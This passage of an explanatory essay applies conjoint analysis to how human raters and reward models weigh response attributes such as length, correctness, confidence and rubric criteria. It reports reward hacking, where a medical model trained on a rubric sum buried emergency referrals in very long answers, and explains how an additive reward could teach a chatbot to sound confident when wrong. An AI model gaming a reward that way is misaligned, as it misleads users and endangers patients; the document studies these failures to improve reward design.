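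Raters' requests for shorter answers indicated how much they cared about length, but their rankings of abstract virtues did not. Raters could leave written feedback after each conversation, and those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

### Length as a stand-in for quality

Few people seem likely to value extra words for their own sake. PRISM offers a clue to what they value instead, because raters also judged their chosen response on several qualities. The longer it was compared with its rivals, the more factual and informative they found it, and the more viewpoints they thought it covered. They also tended to find it more helpful when it had lists and headings. The 5.56 points therefore presumably come partly from useful content that takes space to write, partly from an impression of thoroughness, and perhaps partly from length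 alone. The regression can't separate these.

In later turns of the PRISM conversations, raters compared two responses from the same model, and the effect of length was only 1.84 points. The smaller effect could mean that length partly reflects other differences between responses, but it could also arise because two answers from one model differ less in length.

The mixture matters most when raters can't check what they read. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Real raters are evidently less strict about mistakes than the invented raters in the earlier example, for whom no amount of style could make up for one. An error that a rater fails to notice doesn't lower the response's rating, so the estimated weight on correctness reflects the rater's ability to spot mistakes as well as the wish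 to avoid them.

### What reward models score

A reward model is easier to study than a rater in one respect, because an ordinary linear regression can relate its scores directly to the features of the responses. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL* (unrelated to Scale AI's leaderboard), did this for an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the texts in HH-RLHF for the presence or absence of 19 features. The researchers compared the model's scores with those of an earlier version trained without HH-RLHF.

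In the earlier version, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. After training on HH-RLHF, the harmless text scored 2.09 points higher. The weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training evidently made the model give more weight to harmlessness, as its developers intended, and less to eloquence. A change of scale can't explain these shifts, because the two weights moved in opposite directions and both versions' scores span about 14 points.

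Even so, in 26 percent of the pairs the trained model gave the higher score to the response that the human had rejected, including 8 percent that the earlier version had ranked as the human did. GPT-4 Turbo's labels supported the human's choice in 86 percent of the pairs where both versions had agreed with the human, but in only 34 percent of those where both had disagreed. The human choices may have been noisy, or language models may share a notion of harmlessness that people don't. Revel and colleagues also found that some labels changed when a different language model did the labeling.

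These weights, like those for raters, are correlations. If the harmless texts in HH-RLHF are also more polite, the coefficient for harmlessness can include a reward for politeness. But a reward model will score any text it is given, so researchers can run experiments on it.

### Why rewrite a response twice?

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method in *RATE*. They told GPT-4o to rewrite a response by changing one attribute, such as making a negative film review positive, and leaving everything else alone. The difference in score between the two versions should then be the effect of that attribute. But GPT-4o also corrects typos almost every time, whatever it is told to change, so the difference includes the effect of those corrections.

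Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, changing the attribute back to its original level. One of their tests used an attribute that shouldn't matter at all, whether a review begins with a vowel. A review that began with "It" and was full of typos scored −7.6. Rewritten to begin with a consonant, it scored −5.6, but it had also lost its typos. Rewritten again to begin with "It", still without typos, it scored −5.6. In general,

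original − first rewrite = effect of the attribute + effect of the typos

second rewrite − first rewrite = effect of the attribute

The first line gives −2.0, which wrongly suggests that the reward model gives lower scores to texts that open with a vowel. The second gives zero, because GPT-4o has rewritten both texts and neither has typos. As Reber and colleagues added typos to more of the words in reviews that began with a vowel, the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores became increasingly wrong, while the two-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

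They then applied the method to several leading reward models. The effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than in a plain comparison of averages, so the reward models' well-known bias toward long answers may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. NCSOFT had designed one of the models to correct this and other biases in an earlier model. It had improved less than it seemed, and may have started to penalize complexity instead.

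The double-rewrite result is compatible with the large effect of length in PRISM. It estimates the effect of length alone, so it leaves out the useful content that longer answers often contain, and it was measured on reward models, not people. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting with human voters, which would be closer to a conjoint experiment.

The proof that two rewrites remove the bias requires two assumptions. First, GPT-4o must make the same unintended changes whichever way it changes the attribute. For example, it must fix as many typos when making a review positive as when making it negative. Second, the effect of those unintended changes on the reward must not depend on the attribute. This fails if typos lower the reward for a positive review more than for a negative one. The method then measures the effect of sentiment in clean text, which may differ from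 its effect in the reviews people wrote.

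## Do reward models assume that attributes add up?

The double-rewrite method assumes that typos lower the reward for a positive review as much as for a negative one. Conjoint analysis usually makes the same kind of assumption about every pair of attributes, so an attribute's part-worth doesn't depend on what the other attributes are. Only some reward models make this assumption.

### Additive separability

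Utility is additively separable if it is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute:

u(a) = Σ f_k(a_k)

Here a_k is the profile's level on attribute k, and f_k gives the part-worth of that level. For the invented raters in the earlier example, being concise adds 0.5 to an answer's utility whether the answer is correct or wrong. If they cared about conciseness only in correct answers, no single part-worth for it would fit both cases. *Preference Measurement* gives the example of a fast processor that is worth more in a laptop with a good screen. A model with no term for the combination assigns the extra value to the separate part-worths, which biases them.

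Each f_k can have any shape. For example, the first hundred words of an answer may add more to the total than the tenth hundred, which may even lower it. Additive separability requires only that one attribute not change the f_k of another, and several proposed alternatives to plain sums satisfy this requirement.

Whether utility is additive also depends on its scale. If utility is the product of two positive numbers, its logarithm is a sum and puts all profiles in the same order. A ranking can therefore show only whether some rescaling of utility is additive. The logit model is stricter because it requires the part-worths to add up on the log-odds scale.

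### Two tests that need only rankings

Preferential independence means that a person ranks the levels of one attribute in the same order regardless of the levels of the other attributes. A rater who prefers lists in long answers and prose in short ones violates it. Part-worths can't reproduce this pattern, because the part-worth for lists would have to be both higher and lower than the part-worth for prose.

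Attributes that everyone wants more of usually pass this test, but passing it isn't enough. The theory of conjoint measurement adds a second condition, double cancellation, which needs two attributes with at least three levels each. Suppose a rater ranks nine answers from 1 (best) to 9 (worst):

| | Muddled | Readable | Very clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| One slip | 8 | 5 | 2 |
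| Correct | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Answers get better from left to right in every row and from top to bottom in every column, so preferential independence holds. But the rater puts a readable wrong answer (7th) above a muddled one with a slip (8th). If part-worths add up, going from muddled to readable must be worth more than going from wrong to one slip. The rater also puts a very clear answer with a slip (2nd) above a readable correct one (3rd), so going from readable to very clear must be worth more than going from one slip to correct. Together, these two comparisons imply that the full improvement in clarity is worth more than the full improvement in accuracy, so a very clear wrong answer should rank above a muddled correct one. But the rater puts the very clear wrong answer 6th and the muddled correct one 4th, so no part-worths, on any scale, can produce this ranking.

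In general, the condition is that if (a, y) is at least as good as (b, x), and (b, z) is at least as good as (c, y), then (a, z) is at least as good as (c, x). The levels b and y appear on both sides and cancel out.

The invented rater's ranking isn't unreasonable. Clarity raises an answer with one slip from 8th place to 2nd but raises a wrong answer only to 6th, presumably because a clear explanation of something false isn't much use.

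Both tests apply to a ranking without noise. Real choices are noisy, so a few reversals prove little. Statistical versions of the tests account for this noise, but conjoint analysts more often add a regression term for a particular combination of attributes and check whether the fit improves.

### What the loss and the last layer assume

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on a difference, r(x, c) − r(x, d). It assumes that each response has a value of its own, which doesn't depend on the response beside it, but it doesn't restrict how that value depends on the text, so attributes don't have to add up. For example, the loss is compatible with a reward of 1 for answers that are both correct and concise, and 0 for all others, even though conciseness then matters only in correct answers.

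The network's last layer causes a similar confusion. It does take a weighted sum, but the things it adds up are numbers that the network has computed from the text. One of those numbers could be

max(0, correct + concise − 1),

where each word stands for 1 if the answer has that quality and 0 if it doesn't. The result is 1 only when both hold. With a weight of 0.4 on this number, conciseness is worth 0.4 more in a correct answer than in a wrong one, although the last layer is still linear. Neural networks consist of a great many such operations and can represent very complicated interactions. Whether a trained reward model contains a particular one is a question for experiments.

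Other reward models do add up named attributes. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained one with five outputs, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which a developer has to combine in a weighted sum to get a single reward. It scored 92.4 on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, while a model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The raters had already weighed everything when they judged helpfulness, and the four extra attributes did not improve accuracy. The compositional model of Go and colleagues, with its 13 weighted qualities, is also additive, as are most rubric rewards.

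### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weighted sum gives safety the same weight in a question about explosives as in one about fractions. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to fix this with a reward model called ArmoRM. It gives each response 19 scores, for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network, called the gate, then produces 19 nonnegative weights for each prompt, which sum to one.

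Most of the scores tend to rise with verbosity. ArmoRM therefore subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score from each of them, just large enough to remove the correlation on a reference dataset. The reward is

R(x, y) = Σ g_i(x) · [s_i(x, y) − λ_i · v(x, y)],

where s_i is the i-th score, v the verbosity score, λ_i the size of the correction and g_i the gate's weight.

The gate computes the weights from the network's internal state at the last token of the prompt x, before the response y begins, so every response to a prompt gets the same weights. Within one prompt, the 19 scores therefore do add up. The verbosity correction doesn't change that because, multiplied out, it only adds −Σ g_i(x)·λ_i to the weight on verbosity, which is also the same for every response. In ArmoRM, the prompt can thus interact with each attribute, but the attributes can't interact with each other. For a given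 prompt, the same gain in helpfulness always offsets the loss of one point of safety, even if the response is already dangerous.

This is true of the 19 scores, but not necessarily of features of the text. The helpfulness score comes from a language model's representation of the whole response, so it could depend on how length and formatting interact.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry model that supplied its underlying network. A model with over 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM (340 billion) scored 89.3. ArmoRM had also learned from detailed ratings in eight datasets, so one can't credit the whole gain to the gate. Still, it evidently could rank responses well with an additive structure.

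### Earning back the points for a missed emergency

A rule that adds up attributes is compensatory, meaning that enough of one attribute makes up for a lack of another. Many people would judge harmful or false answers by a non-compensatory rule, under which no amount of style makes up for the harm or the mistake.

A sum can give the same results as such a rule if one weight is larger than all the others combined, as the weight on correctness is for the invented raters. That gets harder as the list of attributes grows. With thirty criteria, the crucial one would need more than half of the total weight. Even then, a response that fails that criterion would score higher if its style improved.

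A rubric is a list of criteria, often a long one, written for a particular prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, a language model acting as judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met, normalized so that prompts with different rubrics are comparable. This reward is additive by construction. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall score, which need not be additive.

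In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained the language model Qwen3-4B to maximize such a sum on medical questions. They then computed two scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each case, like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that practicing clinicians wrote and that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

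The incentive existed before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points.

They then kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
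|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the fourth row, a response gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the criteria are independent, the gain from improving one is proportional to the chance that the response meets all the others. In a group of three, that chance is 81 percent if the model meets each of the other two 90 percent of the time, but 1 percent if it meets each of them 10 percent of the time. In the second case, the model gains little by meeting one easy criterion. The last row is ProRubric, the researchers' own method. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups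 that follow the phases of a consultation, rewrites each group as one description, and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

These changes recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. But every trained model in the table remained far below the untrained one. ProRubric adds up its groups' scores, so extra material still raises the total, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. A version with partial credit within each group reached 36.3, so the harm seems to come from scoring and adding each criterion separately, and a strict all-or-nothing rule may not be needed.

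The results also varied by subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised it by 16.0 in writing, and the researchers could not explain why. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. A language model did all the scoring, even where clinicians had written the criteria. But two judge models given no rubric chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66 and 94 percent of comparisons.

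### Vetoes and screening rules

Several recent methods use a veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum but sets it to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which deals with questions about images, lists pitfalls in its rubric. If the judge confirms that a response contains one, the response loses its credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion.

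Other methods are less drastic. *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, gives a whole dimension a penalty score when the agent violates a strict criterion, but still adds up the dimensions, so a good result on another dimension can offset some of the penalty. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) uses a graph of the dependencies between criteria to reduce the credit for a step when the response missed its prerequisite.

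A veto discards information. If every response to a prompt fails, all of them score zero, and training can't distinguish a response that nearly passed from one that failed badly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a version of this problem after merging all the medical criteria into a single group. In about two thirds of the sets of responses sampled during training, every response received the same reward. Appropriateness held up at 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. A veto also makes the judge's errors more damaging, since one false alarm cancels everything else the response got right.

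People seem to use similar rules when they have too many options to compare in full, first discarding those that fail some condition and then choosing among the rest. In *Logic-Logit*, Zhang, Ren and Li (2025) describe a family that will consider only houses that cost under $500,000 and are either within five miles of a good school or within ten miles of work. Their model builds such rules into a logit by giving each combination of conditions its own weight. Utility is still a sum, but of combinations, much as a neural network's last layer can add up numbers that already contain interactions. The weights are finite, so breaking a rule lowers a house's utility but doesn't strictly exclude it.

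In hospital records covering 14 treatments for sepsis, their rule-based model predicted the doctor's choice about 26 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the best of five neural choice models. The comparison somewhat favors the rule-based model, because the neural models depend on features of the options, and the data described the patients but contained little about the drugs.

### Transforming each reward before adding it

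A gentler approach is to transform each reward before adding it to the sum. Economists often assume that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) apply this assumption to rewards in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*. In the version they tested, a reward r above a threshold τ becomes log(r − τ + 1), and a reward below it becomes β(r − τ). Their best settings were τ = 0 and β = 2, which double any negative reward.

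Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for each. Both plain sums are 2. If only the harmlessness score is transformed, as in the experiment, the first response gets 4 − 4 = 0 and the second gets 1 + log 2, or about 1.69.

The researchers trained a small language model, Gemma 2B, on each kind of sum and had a larger model compare the results. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformation won 75 percent of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent of those on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61 percent, which implies that more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

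Another option is to replace each reward r with log σ(r), which is almost flat when r is well above zero and nearly linear when r is well below zero. Adding these logarithms ranks responses in the same order as multiplying the σ(r) values. If σ(r) is the chance that a response is good enough on one attribute, and these chances are independent, the sum therefore ranks responses by their chance of being good enough on all attributes. A response with a 90 percent chance on each of two attributes has an 81 percent chance of being good enough on both, while a response with chances of 99 and 50 percent has just under a 50 percent chance. Adding the untransformed rewards gives 4.4 for the first response and 4.6 for the second, which ranks the second response higher.

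All these sums are still additively separable, because the transformation only changes the shape of each f_k. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment, a given drop in harmlessness lowers the total by the same amount however helpful the response is, and enough helpfulness can still make up for it. The log-sigmoid comes closer to giving each attribute a veto because it can't rise above zero. Once the other attributes' terms are close to zero, improving those attributes adds almost nothing, so they can't offset a large enough shortfall on one attribute.

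Limits also help when the judge is much surer about some criteria than others. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored each criterion by the judge's log-odds of answering "yes" and weighted all criteria equally. With Mistral-7B as judge, responses that met a criterion scored on average 22 points higher on it than those that didn't, but this gap had a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. Some criteria therefore had more influence than others despite the equal weights, just as an attribute in a conjoint study gains importance when its levels are further apart.

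When the researchers used the correct labels to equalize the gaps, the share of response sets that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. Stretching a criterion with a small gap also stretches the noise in its score. They instead cut off each score at a low and a high value typical of the current set of responses, which raised the share to 77.2 percent. Counting the criteria that the judge marked as met gave 31.4 percent, because it produced so many ties.

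The better response in these percentages is defined as the one that meets more criteria, which assumes that quality is a sum. The training results don't depend on that definition. On a writing benchmark scored by a separate model, Mistral-7B scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw scores, 48.5 with a sigmoid applied to each score, and 52.2 with the cut-offs.

### When the value of a response depends on its rival

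The cut-offs come from the whole set of responses, so the reward for one response depends partly on the others. Raters may also judge a response partly by what it is compared with, without intending to. Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, propose that people compare two items mainly on the features that differ most between them. In the experiment they use as an example, people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B every time, B beat C 67 percent of the time, and A beat C only 70 percent of the time. Under any Bradley–Terry model, A's lead over C is the sum of its lead over B and B's lead over C, so A should have beaten C every time as well. Bower and Balzano note that people comparing A with either of the others notice indentations in the outline, whereas B and C look alike, so people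 have to consider all their features.

Such shifts in attention can produce circular preferences, which no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose a rater values accuracy, brevity and warmth equally but looks only at the attribute on which two answers differ most:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The rater chooses A over B for its accuracy, B over C for its brevity, and C over A for its warmth. The weights never change, and a rater who considered all three attributes would find the answers equally good.

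Bower and Balzano treat choices like these as distortions of a single underlying ranking. Their model recovers that ranking with a regression that uses only the features on which the items in each pair differ most. This requires specifying in advance which features the items have and how many of them people look at, which would be hard to do for AI responses.

Circles can also arise when each rater is consistent but the raters disagree with each other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* considers three responses in a circle, each preferred to the next in two thirds of the pooled comparisons. The log-odds around the circle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.1. No three scores can match them, because the differences between scores around a circle always add up to zero. The best a reward model can do is give all three responses the same score and predict an even split.

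A more powerful network can learn a missing interaction, but it can't resolve circular preferences and may expose more of them. A coarse representation treats many responses as identical, while a finer one distinguishes them and so has to rank them, including those that form circles. In tests on artificial data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, a larger embedding reduced the loss from blurred distinctions but increased the loss from inconsistent preferences. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. Wang, Xiong and colleagues mention an alternative model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. It can represent circles, but it no longer gives each response a score for a language model to maximize.

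### Sums as forecasts and as targets

Ten attributes of two levels each make 1,024 possible profiles. An additive model has 10 part-worths to estimate, and including every interaction between two attributes adds 45 more. The additive model is easier to estimate from limited data, and a developer can read its part-worths and notice, for instance, that length has too large a weight.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that a short list of features can predict preferences fairly well. In the study, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on remembered facts about the person, and the other didn't. A logistic regression on 12 features, using 291 pairs with a clear preference, correctly predicted 72.8 percent of the choices of people whose data it hadn't been trained on. Always guessing the answer without memory would have been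 right 55.0 percent of the time. An existing neural reward model reached 58.8 percent, and a judge model that was given the criteria but weighed them itself reached 59.6 percent. When some of the raters repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same answer in 73.9 percent of the cases where they had first expressed a strong preference, which is only slightly higher than the regression's accuracy.

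The coefficients are easy to interpret. The answer with memory did better when it had more headings (+0.646) or was longer (+0.571) than the other answer, and worse when it made unwarranted assumptions about the user (−0.201). But only the regression had learned from this group of raters, and the researchers didn't compare it with a version that included interactions. The result is good evidence for fitting weights to the raters being modeled, but weaker evidence that attributes add up in their preferences.

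It also seems to conflict with the medical experiment, where a judge's single overall score worked better as a reward than a sum did, probably because the two sums were used differently. The regression only predicted choices between existing answers. In the medical experiment, a language model was trained for hundreds of steps to produce answers that raised the sum, and it found many that the sum overrated. A sum of attributes can therefore predict people's choices well and still be a poor training target.

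Developers can also keep named attributes without relying on their sum. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to produce both an ordinary Bradley–Terry score and a set of attribute scores. It reports that the attribute scores make the Bradley–Terry score harder to exploit on unfamiliar data, and that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline.

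The standard neural reward model assumes that each response has a value that doesn't depend on the response it is compared with, but it does not assume that attributes add up. Reward models that combine named attributes with fixed weights do assume this, and ArmoRM assumes it within each prompt. Most rubric rewards assume it too, except those that use vetoes, all-or-nothing groups or a single overall judgment.

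## Which attributes interact, and how can one tell?

A neural reward model can learn an interaction between attributes only if the interaction affects raters' choices and the comparisons reveal it. Conjoint analysts often leave interactions out of their models. For chatbots, this can be a damaging omission, as with the interaction between correctness and confidence.

### Confidence in right and wrong answers

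Suppose raters like a confident tone in right answers and dislike it in wrong ones. Their utilities, invented for this example, are:

| | Hedged | Confident | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Right | 1.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 |

The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. An additive model has only one part-worth for confidence, and its value depends on how many of the answers are right. If confidence is equally common among right and wrong answers, a linear fit averages the two effects, weighted by the share of answers of each kind. When half of the answers are right, confidence gets a weight of zero, as if raters didn't care about tone. When 80 percent are right, the weight is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.36, even though the raters' tastes are the same.

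*Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) describes a main effect in general terms as a weighted average of an attribute's effects at every combination of the other attributes, with each combination weighted by how common it is.

The weight of +0.36 gives a confident wrong answer a higher score than a hedged wrong one, although the raters prefer the hedged one. A chatbot trained on this additive score would learn to always sound confident. Under the raters' own utilities, an answer with probability p of being right gains 0.6p − 0.6(1 − p) from confidence, which is positive only if p is above 0.5. Constant confidence is therefore the best policy for a chatbot that is right 80 percent of the time and can't tell which of its answers are wrong. A chatbot that can tell to some extent should hedge the answers that are probably wrong, but the additive score rewards confidence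 in those answers too.

### Percentage points can mislead

The effect of confidence changes sign, so no rescaling of utility can make these preferences additive. Rescaling can create or remove milder interactions, in which an effect changes size but not sign.

If two attributes each add exactly 1 to a response's utility and its rival has a utility of 0, the response wins 50 percent of the time with neither attribute, 73 percent with one, and 88 percent with both. The first attribute adds 23 percentage points and the second only 15, because the logistic curve flattens as the win rate approaches 100 percent. A linear regression on the win rates will therefore show an interaction of −8 points between two attributes that don't interact. It can also miss a real interaction. If the second attribute had added another 23 points, the effects would look additive in percentage points, but a win rate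 of 96 percent corresponds to a utility of about 3.2, which is 1.2 more than the two attributes add separately.

Log-odds are the natural scale for reward models because the scores are in those units. Political scientists who run conjoint experiments tend to report percentage points. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) fits a logit with a term for every pair of attribute levels and converts the results into differences in probability. Some of an interaction in percentage points may therefore come from the shape of the logistic curve. But the curve can't change the sign of an effect, because it always rises, so an attribute that lowers utility also lowers the win rate.

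### When a list gets the credit

Now add a third attribute, whether the answer contains a list, and assume that raters don't care about lists at all. Three attributes with two levels each make eight profiles. To save effort, a researcher might test only these four:

| Answer | List | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confident | Yes | 1.6 |
| Right, hedged | No | 1.0 |
| Wrong, confident | No | −0.6 |
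| Wrong, hedged | Yes | 0 |

This standard design is called a half-fraction. Every level appears twice, and every pair of levels from two different attributes appears once. If the attributes' effects add up, the design gives correct part-worths with half the profiles.

Among the four profiles tested, answers with a list have an average utility of 0.8 and those without one have 0.2, so the researcher concludes that a list is worth 0.6, when its true value is zero. The error can't be detected from the fit, because part-worths of 1.6 for being right, 0 for confidence and 0.6 for a list reproduce all four utilities exactly. The list appears in exactly those answers where correctness and confidence are both present or both absent. Its column in the regression is therefore identical to the column for the interaction between correctness and confidence, and the interaction's effect is attributed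 to the list. Statisticians call two such effects aliases. The other four profiles would have given the list a part-worth of −0.6, and all eight together would have given the correct value.

Eight profiles are enough to estimate seven effects: three main effects, three interactions between two attributes, and one among all three. Four profiles allow only three comparisons, so each main effect cannot be separated from an interaction. Egami and Imai (2017), in *Causal Interaction*, therefore rule out fractional designs for studying interactions. They require every combination to have some chance of appearing, however small.

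Drawing each attribute at random meets this requirement, and Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto recommend it in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis*. But their own experiment on attitudes to immigrants excluded implausible profiles, such as a doctor who never went to college, so the data can't show how people would judge that combination. They also criticize an earlier study that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Its readers evidently responded to the combined change, but nobody can tell which part of it they responded to.

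Existing preference data can have the same problem by accident. If nearly all the confident answers in a dataset are also long, it is hard to tell whether tone matters more in long answers than in short ones.

### Average effects and conditional effects

Hainmueller and colleagues introduced the average marginal component effect (AMCE). It is the change in a profile's chance of being chosen when one attribute changes level, averaged over everything else, including the competing profile. It doesn't require a logit model or a theory of how people decide.

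The AMCE can be zero for an attribute that matters a great deal. Suppose raters compare answers drawn at random from the four kinds in the first example. Confidence raises a right answer's chance of winning from 60 to 72 percent and lowers a wrong answer's from 40 to 28 percent, so its AMCE is zero. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedy, the conditional AMCE, which holds a second attribute fixed. The conditional AMCE of confidence is about +11.5 points for right answers and −11.5 for wrong ones. The interaction is the difference between these, 23 points.

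These figures still depend on the share of answers that are right. If that share is 80 percent, the conditional effects become +13.3 and −9.7 points, and the AMCE of confidence rises from zero to +8.7 points.

Egami and Imai address a different weakness, which is that the size of a conventional interaction depends on the analyst's choice of baseline levels when attributes have more than two levels. Their average marginal interaction effect instead measures what a combination adds beyond the average effects of its parts. In the balanced example, the utilities average 0.5 overall, 1.3 for right answers and 0.5 for confident ones. Those averages predict 1.3 for an answer that is right and confident, but its actual utility is 1.6, so the combination adds 0.3. Being wrong and hedged also adds 0.3, while the other two combinations each subtract 0.3. Differences between these amounts don't depend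 on any baseline.

### Too many interactions to test

The immigration experiment had nine attributes with 2 to 11 levels each, which make about 1.5 million possible profiles. Egami and Imai report that 1,407 American adults judged five pairs each, about 7,000 in all. An additive model of these data has 41 part-worths, and including every interaction between two attributes adds another 708. If all 708 were zero and a researcher tested each at the usual 5 percent level, about 35 would still look significant by chance.

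Real interactions are also hard to detect. In a balanced design with two levels per attribute, an interaction is the difference between two effects, each estimated from half of the data, so its standard error is twice that of a main effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as a main effect therefore takes about 16 times as many comparisons. According to Egami and Imai, very few applied researchers studied interactions at all, which is not surprising given how much data they require.

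Ham, Imai and Janson (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis*, start with the broader question of whether an attribute matters in any way, given the others. They answer it with a conditional randomization test. To test confidence, for example, they have a computer randomly assign new values of confidence to the profiles, with the same probabilities as in the experiment, and leave the other attributes and the choices unchanged. The computer then recalculates some measure of how well confidence helps predict the choices. If only 9 of 999 reassignments give a value at least as high as the real data, the p-value is 10/1,000, or 0.01.

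The measure can come from any machine-learning model, and the p-value is valid even if that model is wrong, because it relies only on the researcher's randomization. The test could detect the effect of confidence even though its AMCE is zero, if the model can learn interactions. Such a result would show that opposite effects cancel out, but not where. They could cancel between right and wrong answers, or between raters who like confidence and raters who don't.

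Language models that stand in for raters seem to reproduce main effects better than combinations of attributes. Hung and colleagues replicated six published conjoint studies with models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of the respondents. The models often chose profiles with each attribute level about as frequently as people did. They did poorly on the distribution of whole profiles and on effect sizes, even though the published results might have been in their training data.

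### Crossing the rewrites

With a reward model, one can test for an interaction without collecting any choices. Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite method changes one attribute at a time, but the same approach could change two. A language model would rewrite each answer into all four versions in the first table, and the reward model would score them. The interaction is

[r(right, confident) − r(right, hedged)] − [r(wrong, confident) − r(wrong, hedged)],

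averaged over many prompts. Every combination exists for every prompt, so nothing is aliased by design. The scores are already in log-odds, so the curve can't create a false interaction either.

All four versions should be rewrites, including the one that matches the original, so that rewriting removes typos from all of them. Some other side effects also cancel. If making an answer confident always shortens it by a sentence, the resulting penalty appears in both brackets and cancels, provided it is the same for right and wrong answers. A side effect that occurs in only one version doesn't cancel. For example, the language model might invent false evidence to make a wrong answer sound confident, and the result would then include the penalty for that evidence.

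Reber and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of interactions. They estimate an attribute's effect separately for responses that have it and responses that lack it, and report that the two effects can differ substantially. The effects would be equal if the attribute added the same amount to every response, so a difference suggests that its value depends on something else in the response or the prompt. Rewriting errors could also produce a difference if adding the attribute introduces different errors than removing it.

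### Why do additive models predict so well?

Marketing researchers mostly manage without modeling interactions. A common rule of thumb, associated with Jordan Louviere's work on choice experiments, is that main effects account for 70 to 90 percent of the variance a model can explain and interactions between two attributes for another 5 to 15 percent. The psychologists Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan offered an explanation in 1974, which was that linear models predict well when each attribute affects judgments in one direction, even if the size of the effect varies.

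For example, an answer might be worth 1 if it is both correct and concise, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations of correctness and concision are equally common, the two main effects still explain two thirds of the variance in utility.

An additive model can explain most of the variance and still be seriously wrong. In the balanced confidence example, main effects explain 88 percent of the variance, which is within the rule of thumb. Correctness accounts for all of that, and the additive model gets the effect of confidence wrong in every answer. This error matters when training a chatbot, though it may not when forecasting sales.

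Additive models also fit badly when people don't weigh attributes against each other. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated choices under five rules and tried to predict them with four kinds of model. Under one rule, the lexicographic semiorder, people consider attributes in order of importance and decide on the first one where the options differ noticeably. Flexible models generally predicted better than an ordinary logit under all the rules. Their advantage doesn't measure how common interactions are, because three of the five rules were additive. In one of these, people had an ideal level for each attribute, such as the size of a car, and disliked deviations in either direction, a preference that requires a curved part-worth rather than a straight line.

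### Does the prompt change what raters want?

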